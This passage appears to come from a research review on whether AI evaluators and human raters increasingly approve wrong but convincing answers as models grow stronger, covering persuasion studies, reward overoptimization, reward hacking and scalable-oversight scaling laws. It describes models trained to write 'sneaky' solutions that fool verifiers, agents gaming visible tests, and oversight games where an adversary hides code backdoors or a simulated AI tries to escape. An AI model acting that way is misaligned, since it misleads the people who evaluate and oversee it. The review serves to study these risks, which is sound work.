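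The results also depended on how much stronger the prover was than the verifier. The training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, it became unstable and produced nonsense. With a verifier as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier never became more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a model like itself, but they can't rule out poor tuning. If they are right, resemblance between model and judge is a concern as well as a widening gap, because it makes the judge easier to exploit.

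All of this concerns problems that a schoolchild could solve with a pencil, so most of the difficulty came from the 45-second limit.

### Changing opinions

By far the largest human samples come from research on political persuasion. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 24 models of very different sizes write messages on ten American political issues, and tested the messages on 25,982 people. Larger models were more persuasive, but the returns diminished so sharply that the leading models of the time were only slightly more persuasive than models less than a tenth of their size. Much of the difference came from whether a model could write a coherent message on the right topic. Once the researchers adjusted for that, size no longer had a significant effect.

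A second study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), tested conversations instead of single messages. It covered 19 models, 707 issues and 76,977 participants. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 percentage points of opinion change for a tenfold increase in computing power, but training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompts raised it by up to 27%. The researchers also checked more than 460,000 of the models' claims. Where training or prompting made models more persuasive, it also made their claims less accurate.

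That last result looks a lot like a gap between approval and correctness, and it involves real people on a large scale. There are still several steps between moving an opinion and getting a wrong answer approved:

- Many political questions have no right answer, so a change of opinion can't be scored as a mistake. Someone can also be persuaded by claims that are all true.
- The outcome is an average movement along a scale. A person who goes from strongly opposing a policy to mildly opposing it counts as persuaded but hasn't accepted the conclusion.
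- Nobody asked the participants to check anything, whereas evaluators in the RLHF experiments had to judge whether the output was right.
- The less accurate conversations were more persuasive on average, which doesn't show that the false claims did the persuading. A model that packs in more facts may be more persuasive because of the quantity, and make more errors for the same reason.

The political studies therefore support a fairly limited point. Training towards an audience's reaction changes persuasiveness more than size does, and accuracy can suffer.

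In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* reported that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. These results raise the estimate of how persuasive current systems can be. But neither giving to a charity nor changing a political opinion is a judgment about whether a factual claim is true, and outperforming skilled people does not show that stronger models are more persuasive than weaker ones.

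### Long answers that start well

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a preprint from July, looks at where errors occur within a long answer. Eleven openly available models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters wrote biographies and answered general questions, and a Claude model with web search checked each claim. Larger models made far fewer unsupported claims at the start of an answer, but their error rate rose more steeply as the answer went on.

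The table below shows the figures for three of the Qwen3 models on general questions. The error rate in the last column is approximate and calculated from the two columns before it.

| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise by the end | Unsupported at the end | Supported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | about 72% | 37.1% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | about 42% | 65.0% |
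| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | about 28% | 75.2% |

The largest model was the most accurate at the start, at the end and overall, so the title claims more than these figures support. The title's claim depends on measuring the rise in errors in relative terms. On biographies, 97% of the smallest model's opening claims were already unsupported, so its error rate could hardly rise by more than 3%, while a model that starts at 11% has much more room for an increase. In percentage points, the rises in the table are roughly 9, 20 and 17, so the smallest model differs from the others, but the rise does not grow steadily with size. On the other two sets of prompts, the 32-billion model's claims were supported slightly less often overall than the 14-billion model's.

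Chakrabarti also found that one unsupported claim makes another more likely. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely to follow another unsupported claim as to follow a supported one. At eight billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71. Larger models made errors less often, but their errors came in clusters. Automatic detectors that rely on the model's own uncertainty reacted about 30% less to the later errors in a cluster than to the first.

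These results suggest how a stronger model might mislead a careful reader, though they don't measure human approval. Someone who checks the first few claims of a long answer and finds them all true will probably trust the rest. That check gives an accurate impression of the smallest model's answers, which are as bad at the beginning as later on, but too favourable an impression of the largest model's, where the error rate at the end is more than twice that at the beginning. Spreading the same number of checks over the whole answer would avoid this problem.

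The measurements also warrant caution. Nobody compared the Claude model's labels with human ones, and the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, whereas people would have it on for difficult questions.

Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes research in which chatbots summarising scientific articles often turned limited findings into general ones. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did this more than older models, and asking for accuracy appeared to make the problem worse. A sweeping conclusion may well sound better to a lay reader than a hedged one, which would make these errors persuasive as well as frequent. But the research compared summaries with articles and didn't test whether readers believed the summaries.

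### What is known about current models

The consultancy, avoidance and legibility results all come from models released by early 2024. Zhou and colleagues also left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning, both of which are now common. More reasoning could help a model avoid the mistakes that people used to accept, or it could produce longer and more polished defences of the mistakes that remain. We can't tell from the older results which effect is larger.

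None of the studies in this section tests how often human evaluators accept wrong answers from 2026 frontier models. The nearest evidence is from First Proof, where mathematicians disagreed mostly about proofs from the better systems. This could be because stronger systems make subtler mistakes, or because they produce more proofs that are borderline acceptable. Disagreement among experts also doesn't show that any of them accepted a false proof.

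The best evidence that selecting for approval makes wrong answers more convincing as models get stronger comes from experiments in which a model is the judge, and the best evidence from people is about opinions. In studies with people, model size alone has at most a small effect.

| Study | What varied | Who judged | Result with stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, consultancy | Underlying model and computation when answering | A model. People judged only the strongest consultant | More agreement, less accurate judges |
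| The same study, debate | The same | Models. People judged only the strongest debaters | More accurate judges |
| Zhou and colleagues | Size, instruction tuning and human feedback | Automatic scoring. People's verdicts are not split by model | More right answers, and more wrong answers in place of non-answers |
| Kirchner and colleagues, correctness only | Amount of training | 75 people, 45 seconds each | Solutions harder to judge |
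| Kirchner and colleagues, correctness and legibility | Rounds of training | The same people. Ten others judged the sneaky solutions | Helpful solutions easier to judge, sneaky ones harder (flawed pilot) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, single messages | Size | 25,982 people, on their opinions | Slightly more persuasive, with diminishing returns |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations | Size, training and prompts | 76,977 people, on their opinions | More persuasive, mainly through training and prompts, which also lowered accuracy |
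| Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026 | AI systems against expert persuaders | People, on opinions and donations | AI more persuasive than the experts |
| Chakrabarti | Size | A model with web search, on truth only | More accurate overall in most cases, with a steeper relative decline within each answer |
| Utrecht University | Generation | Comparison with the original articles, on accuracy only | More exaggeration |

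## Should the gap grow as models become more capable?

There is little direct evidence from people, so expectations about future systems rest largely on argument. Some arguments imply that persuasive wrong answers will become a bigger problem, while others imply that better models will mostly remove the problem. People disagree partly because they mean different things by "the gap".

### Three quantities that can move apart

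Suppose that evaluators always approve 80% of right answers, and compare three invented cases.

| Case | Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers approved | Approval | Approval-correctness gap | Approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weaker model | 40% | 30% | 60% | 0 points | 20% |
| B: stronger model, same tasks | 10% | 70% | 79% | −11 points | 9% |
| C: stronger model, harder tasks | 40% | 70% | 76% | +16 points | 37% |

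From A to B, wrong answers become more than twice as convincing, but the gap shrinks and someone who relies on approved answers is misled less than half as often. From A to C, all three get worse. The false positive rate is the same in B and C, so we can't tell from it which of these situations we are in.

Let w be the share of answers that are wrong, f the share of wrong answers approved and h the share of right answers approved. The formula for the gap given earlier is then wf − (1 − w)(1 − h), and

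odds that an approved answer is wrong = [w / (1 − w)] × (f / h)

Greater model accuracy can offset a rise in f, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept. If evaluators start in case A and end up accepting every wrong answer, f rises by a factor of 3.3. Based on the odds, approved answers are still at least as reliable as before if the model is now wrong at most one time in six.

The quantity that matters depends on the purpose. A developer who uses approval to measure progress should care about the gap, and a user who acts on approved answers should care about how many of them are wrong. The false positive rate matters most to someone who needs to catch a particular kind of error, such as a security flaw, however rare it is.

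### Optimisation finds evaluators' weaknesses

The most general argument for growth is that training searches for whatever scores well, and stronger models should be better at this search. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the results of such a search in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of outputs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimised language models against the proxies and recorded the gold score.

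They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which describes how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. The gold score R first rose and then fell:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α reflects how fast the real gains come at first, and β reflects how fast errors in the proxy reduce them. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

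Further optimisation starts to do harm where the slope is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was about the same for all sizes of reward model, while β fell as the reward model grew. To take invented values, if β fell from a third of α to a quarter, the peak would move from d ≈ 7 to d ≈ 20 and double in height. More comparison data also helped, although below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly learned anything.

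The size of the model under training made much less difference. The 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the difference between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is evidence against the idea that a stronger model exploits a given reward more, but it comes from only two model sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the formulas might fail for models that could.

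Later results on model size are mixed:

- In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the reward came from a language model that judged answers. When this judge reasoned before its verdict, the largest model under training (8 billion parameters) reached the highest peak but declined earliest, after about 130 steps. A 4-billion model peaked at about 320 steps, and smaller ones near the end of the run. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger models simply did better.
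- *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites this work as showing that a 6.9-billion model over-optimises less than a 1-billion one.
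- Wang, whose own comparisons of model size gave mixed results, notes that two sizes cannot rule out a threshold above which exploitation suddenly begins. An earlier study of misspecified rewards had found such jumps.

None of these experiments measured the gap between approval and correctness. Gao's gold model imitates annotators' preferences, so a falling gold score means that simulated annotator approval falls. In this case, the model exploits its reward model without persuading people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the mismatch between people's labels and what people want.

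This limits the benefit of larger reward models, because a better reward model predicts all of people's verdicts more accurately, including the mistaken ones. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model trained on fresh ratings each time, raises the final gold score by βd log k. Fresh ratings can correct the reward model's own errors, but they won't reveal a flaw that people keep missing.

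The mathematics can still apply if we treat approval as the proxy and correctness as the target. In the simplest model, approval equals quality plus independent noise, such as how confident an answer sounds. If both follow bell curves, the share of any gain in approval that reflects a gain in quality is

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

When quality and noise vary equally, half of each gain in reward reflects better quality, so quality and the gap both rise with more optimisation. If the reward carries almost no information about quality, nearly all of the gain is noise, as roughly happened in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment. A stronger model could raise or lower the share of the gain that is real, because it can produce more correct answers but also more incorrect ones that sound right.

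Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They derive an upper limit on the improvement in true reward:

improvement ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true reward among answers, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of M, more optimisation can't help without more data. Because of the logarithm, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on how much optimisation can help by only about 40%.

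In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters. The best achievable reward followed the predicted curve closely (R² from 0.95 to 0.99), although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several settings. Developers who increase optimisation faster than they collect ratings should therefore expect to waste more of that optimisation. But the theory assumes that the starting model has no information about which answers are better. A stronger model usually has some, so the theory leaves out much of what improves with capability.

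### Do the errors that remain look better?

The gap could also grow without training for approval. As a model improves, it will probably stop contradicting itself and making arithmetic slips before it stops making subtle mistakes, so its remaining errors will be harder to notice on average.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025; a different Zhou from those cited earlier) give the best evidence for this in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge every model's solutions without an answer key. The judges rejected a smaller share of the wrong solutions when the solver was stronger. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. In this report's terms, its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%.

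For this comparison, the researchers used only problems on which every solver had produced at least one wrong solution, so stronger solvers' errors can't look better merely because they come from different problems. Another model inspected the solutions and found fewer surface errors, such as self-contradictions, in those by stronger solvers. Their wrong solutions tended to follow consistently from an early mistake, such as a missed case.

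The drop from 68% to 17% may overstate the general effect, because Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are related and could share blind spots, but the same trend appeared with nearly all the judges. More importantly, no people took part, and a model that checks a solution by reasoning through it may be especially vulnerable to a coherent argument that starts from a false premise.

The same study also shows why a higher false positive rate doesn't necessarily leave users worse off. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was right 10.3 points more often than Gemma2-9B. When the researchers kept only the solutions that GPT-4o approved, its lead shrank to 2.5 points. GPT-4o had filtered out more of the weaker model's errors, but the stronger model's approved solutions were still right slightly more often. This looks like the move from case A to case B.

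### When the evaluator stops improving

People can catch a model's mistakes partly because they have knowledge the model lacks. This advantage shrinks as models' knowledge grows. Recchia and colleagues think it partly explains why Bowman's participants succeeded. They also summarise a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. The combination usually outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

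That pattern is relevant because it involves human judgement. But it describes accuracy, not the acceptance of wrong answers, and people can make a good system's results worse by rejecting right answers as well as by accepting wrong ones. The review also found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but this average loss did not appear among studies from 2022 and 2023.

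Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, turn the argument into a formula. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an adversary, and give each an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. The overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G is the overseer's rating in that particular game and E_H the adversary's. (They call the players Guard and Houdini.) Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer who is 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one who is 400 points behind wins 9%.

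A player's rating in the game also depends on general ability. Engels and colleagues assume that it stays flat until the player is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and then levels off when the game has nothing left to learn. The slope of the line is m_G for overseers and m_H for adversaries. Suppose the overseer has general ability g and the adversary is Δ points more able. On the sloping part,

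E_H − E_G = constant + (m_H − m_G)g + m_H Δ

If overseers are models that improve alongside the models they oversee, Δ stays the same and only the difference between the slopes matters. Oversight then gets easier wherever m_G is larger than m_H. An unaided person's ability stays about the same, so Δ grows and the odds of successful oversight worsen unless m_H is close to zero.

The slopes differed a good deal between the four games that Engels and colleagues tested:

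| Game | Adversary's skill as general ability rises | Overseer's skill as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia: one player hides among villagers | Rises | Rises faster |
| Debate: two models try to convince a judge | Flat | Rises |
| Backdoor Code: a program hides a malicious function | Rises steeply | Nearly flat |
| Wargames: a simulated AI tries to escape | Mostly flat | Rises |

Backdoor Code is the game closest to Wen and colleagues' programming task, and it uses the same collection of problems. More capable adversaries won more often in this game because they more often produced a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely than those of less capable models to get past the overseer. This is some evidence against the argument that a more capable model's remaining errors always look better.

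Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight of an adversary 400 points above the first overseer succeeds 9.4% of the time in Wargames, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in Debate. Even the Debate result is poor, because a judge who guessed would succeed half the time. These estimates already assume the best number of intermediate steps, with each overseer checking a stronger one.

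The figures depend heavily on the assumption that the trends are linear. General ability was a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, and the models tested ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two of them were 400 points apart. That rating comes from visitors' votes, so approval is part of how ability is defined. Every player was a language model, and the adversaries were told to win, whereas a model trained on approval may have no such aim. The formula is most useful for showing that we would need to know how quickly a model's ability to mislead *people* rises with its general ability.

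### Harder tasks

People tend to give better models harder tasks. If a developer keeps moving to tasks on which the latest model is wrong 40% of the time, the results will never show the gains in accuracy that separate case B from case C.

On harder tasks, evaluators may accept more wrong answers because they can't find the flaw, or reject more right answers because they can't follow the reasoning. Earlier experiments on model judges led Kenton and colleagues to suspect the first effect. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found mainly the second. On harder problems, their judges accepted fewer right solutions, while their acceptance of wrong ones showed no consistent trend. The judges often worked out their own answer for comparison and got it wrong. In the hard group of problems, this happened in 39.1% of the cases where a judge rejected a right solution.

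People could well behave differently, because a person who can't attempt the problem has no wrong answer of their own to compare with and may defer. But if they do accept fewer right answers, the gap becomes misleading, because it can shrink while evaluators get worse. Suppose evaluators in case C approve only 60% of right answers instead of 80%. The gap drops from 16 points to 4, while the share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 37% to 44%.

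### Does being right become the easier way to win approval?

The main argument against the gap growing is that a capable model depends less on persuasive wrong answers to win approval. If it can find the right answer, and evaluators prefer right answers, then rewarding approval also rewards correctness. The repaired run by Chandna and colleagues fits this argument, since accuracy rose with the reward once the model could read the full stories.

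The three cases show when the incentive holds. Approval is (1 − w)h + wf. Cutting the share of wrong answers by one point therefore raises approval by h − f hundredths of a point per percentage point, or more simply:

| Case | Gain in approval from 1 point fewer wrong answers | Gain in approval from accepting 1 point more of the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| B | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
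| C | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |

In case A, improving correctness raises reward slightly more than improving persuasion does. In case C, improving persuasion raises it four times as much as improving correctness, because evaluators approve wrong answers almost as readily as right ones. As wrong answers become more convincing, f approaches h and the reward for being right disappears. The argument against growth is therefore strongest where evaluators are still good at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, the table doesn't include how difficult each kind of improvement is, and being right may be so easy for a strong model that even a small reward is enough.

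In practice, stronger models seem to take the honest route more often when it is open to them. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents visible tests to pass and then scored their programs on hidden ones. Nearly all did well on the visible tests, but stronger models did much better on the hidden ones, so the difference between their two scores was smaller, though still above zero even for the strongest. The study compared existing models that differ in many ways and measured their ability with a general-knowledge test, so it doesn't isolate the cause of this pattern.

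*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to doing that, because it trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with the same weak judge, which gave medical answers credit for meeting points on a checklist. All three models reached a similar reward, and a separate reference panel rated the larger models' answers higher. But among the points for which a model newly earned credit, the share that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate at every size.

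*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a larger model and a better reward each reduced reward hacking, and that combining them reduced it most. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with the better reward still had a reward hacking rate of 11.9%. Together, these experiments suggest that greater capability improves correctness fairly reliably but does less to reduce problems caused by the reward's remaining flaws.

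### Does checking keep pace with answering?

Evaluators can use search tools, test generators and other models as critics, and all of these improve too. If checking is generally easier than answering, a critic no stronger than the model it checks might be enough.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three versions of this idea that people tend to run together:

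- **Computational.** Many problems are much easier to check than to solve. Finding the prime factors of a large number takes a long time, while multiplying them takes an instant. This advantage doesn't depend on who solved the problem, so it should survive however strong models become.
- **Factual.** A model may recognise a fact that it can't recall. This depends on what the model learned from its data.
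- **Aesthetic.** People and models can prefer writing that they couldn't produce. There is no objective answer against which to check the preference.

Researchers studied factual knowledge by training eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce it. In most of them, the gap between these abilities then closed as both approached their maximum. After further training on unrelated facts, the models forgot how to produce the answers sooner than how to recognise them.

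So for facts, a model is better at checking answers than giving them mainly during a middle stage, between being able to do neither and being able to do both. Tests on recent commercial models, including GPT 5.4, fitted the same sequence. The models could both recall and verify recent share prices, which many sources report, but never fully reached this last stage with winning lottery numbers.

A less reassuring result comes from Davidson and colleagues. When they replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both versions as correct. A critic of this kind would approve an outdated claim that it would never make itself. This problem arose without any training to persuade.

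As models become more accurate, a critic also has to improve to remain useful, because accepting every answer becomes harder to beat. A critic that judges 80% of answers correctly does better than accepting everything when 40% of answers are wrong, but worse when 10% are.

Strong critics may not be much better than weak ones in the cases that matter most. Zhou, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters for mathematics solutions. GPT-4o's advantage almost vanished on the hardest problems and on solutions by strong models. When the solvers were strong, filtering with either critic raised the share of correct answers by at most about 10 percentage points. Critics that reason at greater length did somewhat better, and current ones are much stronger than GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-7B. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that critics will automatically improve as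 fast as the models they check.

All of this concerns models checking models. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study did benefit from a model's help, but a critic can lower the rate at which people accept wrong answers only if they also believe its objections to a convincing answer.

### Replacing approval, and defending the truth

Developers have less need to train on approval as more tasks get rewards that check the answer directly. Besides the answer keys and program tests described earlier, Yang and colleagues list formal proofs and observable changes in a simulated environment. These checks largely remove the incentive to persuade, although models can still exploit a weak test, as *SpecBench* shows.

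This should reduce the problem on average, but approval would still be used mainly where answers are hardest to check. The average false positive rate across all tasks could therefore fall while the rate on tasks that still depend on approval rises. Yang and colleagues also warn that models and the evaluators trained alongside them may adapt to each other while performance on independent measures stalls or declines.

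The last argument against a growing gap is that the truth is easier to defend. A false claim has to conflict with something, and a careful opponent can find the conflict. Debate relies on this, and in Engels's version, judges improved with general ability while debaters did not. That result is weaker evidence for the argument than it seems, because two matched debaters who both become more persuasive mostly cancel each other out. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* describes the gain in judges' accuracy from stronger debaters as only modest.

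The false positive rate will grow unless the advantage of true claims increases at least as fast as models' skill at defending false ones. In the consultancy experiments described earlier, where nobody argued for the other side, selecting better arguments helped wrong answers more than right ones. A true claim can also be harder to explain than a false one, particularly when the evidence for it is technical.

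### When each quantity should rise or fall

The arguments don't point to a single trend, because they concern different parts of the two formulas.

| Quantity | Should rise if | Should fall if | Should stay level if |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Remaining errors lose their visible signs, or the reward shares the evaluators' blind spots | Evaluators gain a check that doesn't depend on how convincing the answer is | Extra ability produces more right answers but leaves the remaining errors just as visible |
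| Approval-correctness gap | Approval rises faster than accuracy | Accuracy rises faster than approval | The two rise together |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | f/h grows by a larger factor than the odds of a wrong answer shrink | The odds of a wrong answer shrink by a larger factor | The two factors cancel |

On a fixed set of tasks, the situation will most likely move from case A towards case B. The false positive rate rises because obvious errors are filtered out and evaluators become more trusting, while approved answers become more reliable. Case C is more likely where people keep choosing harder tasks, have no independent check and still use approval as the reward. There is better evidence for B, though nearly all of it comes from model judges, while C is supported mostly by argument.

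Most users will face a mixture of cases B and C. If a fifth of a stronger model's work resembles C and the rest resembles B, about 14% of its approved answers are wrong, compared with 20% for the weaker model in case A. The stronger model's approved answers are less reliable than the weaker model's only if more than about 41% of its work resembles C. But even when only a fifth does, those hard tasks account for half of the wrong answers that evaluators approve, and an average over all tasks would hide this.
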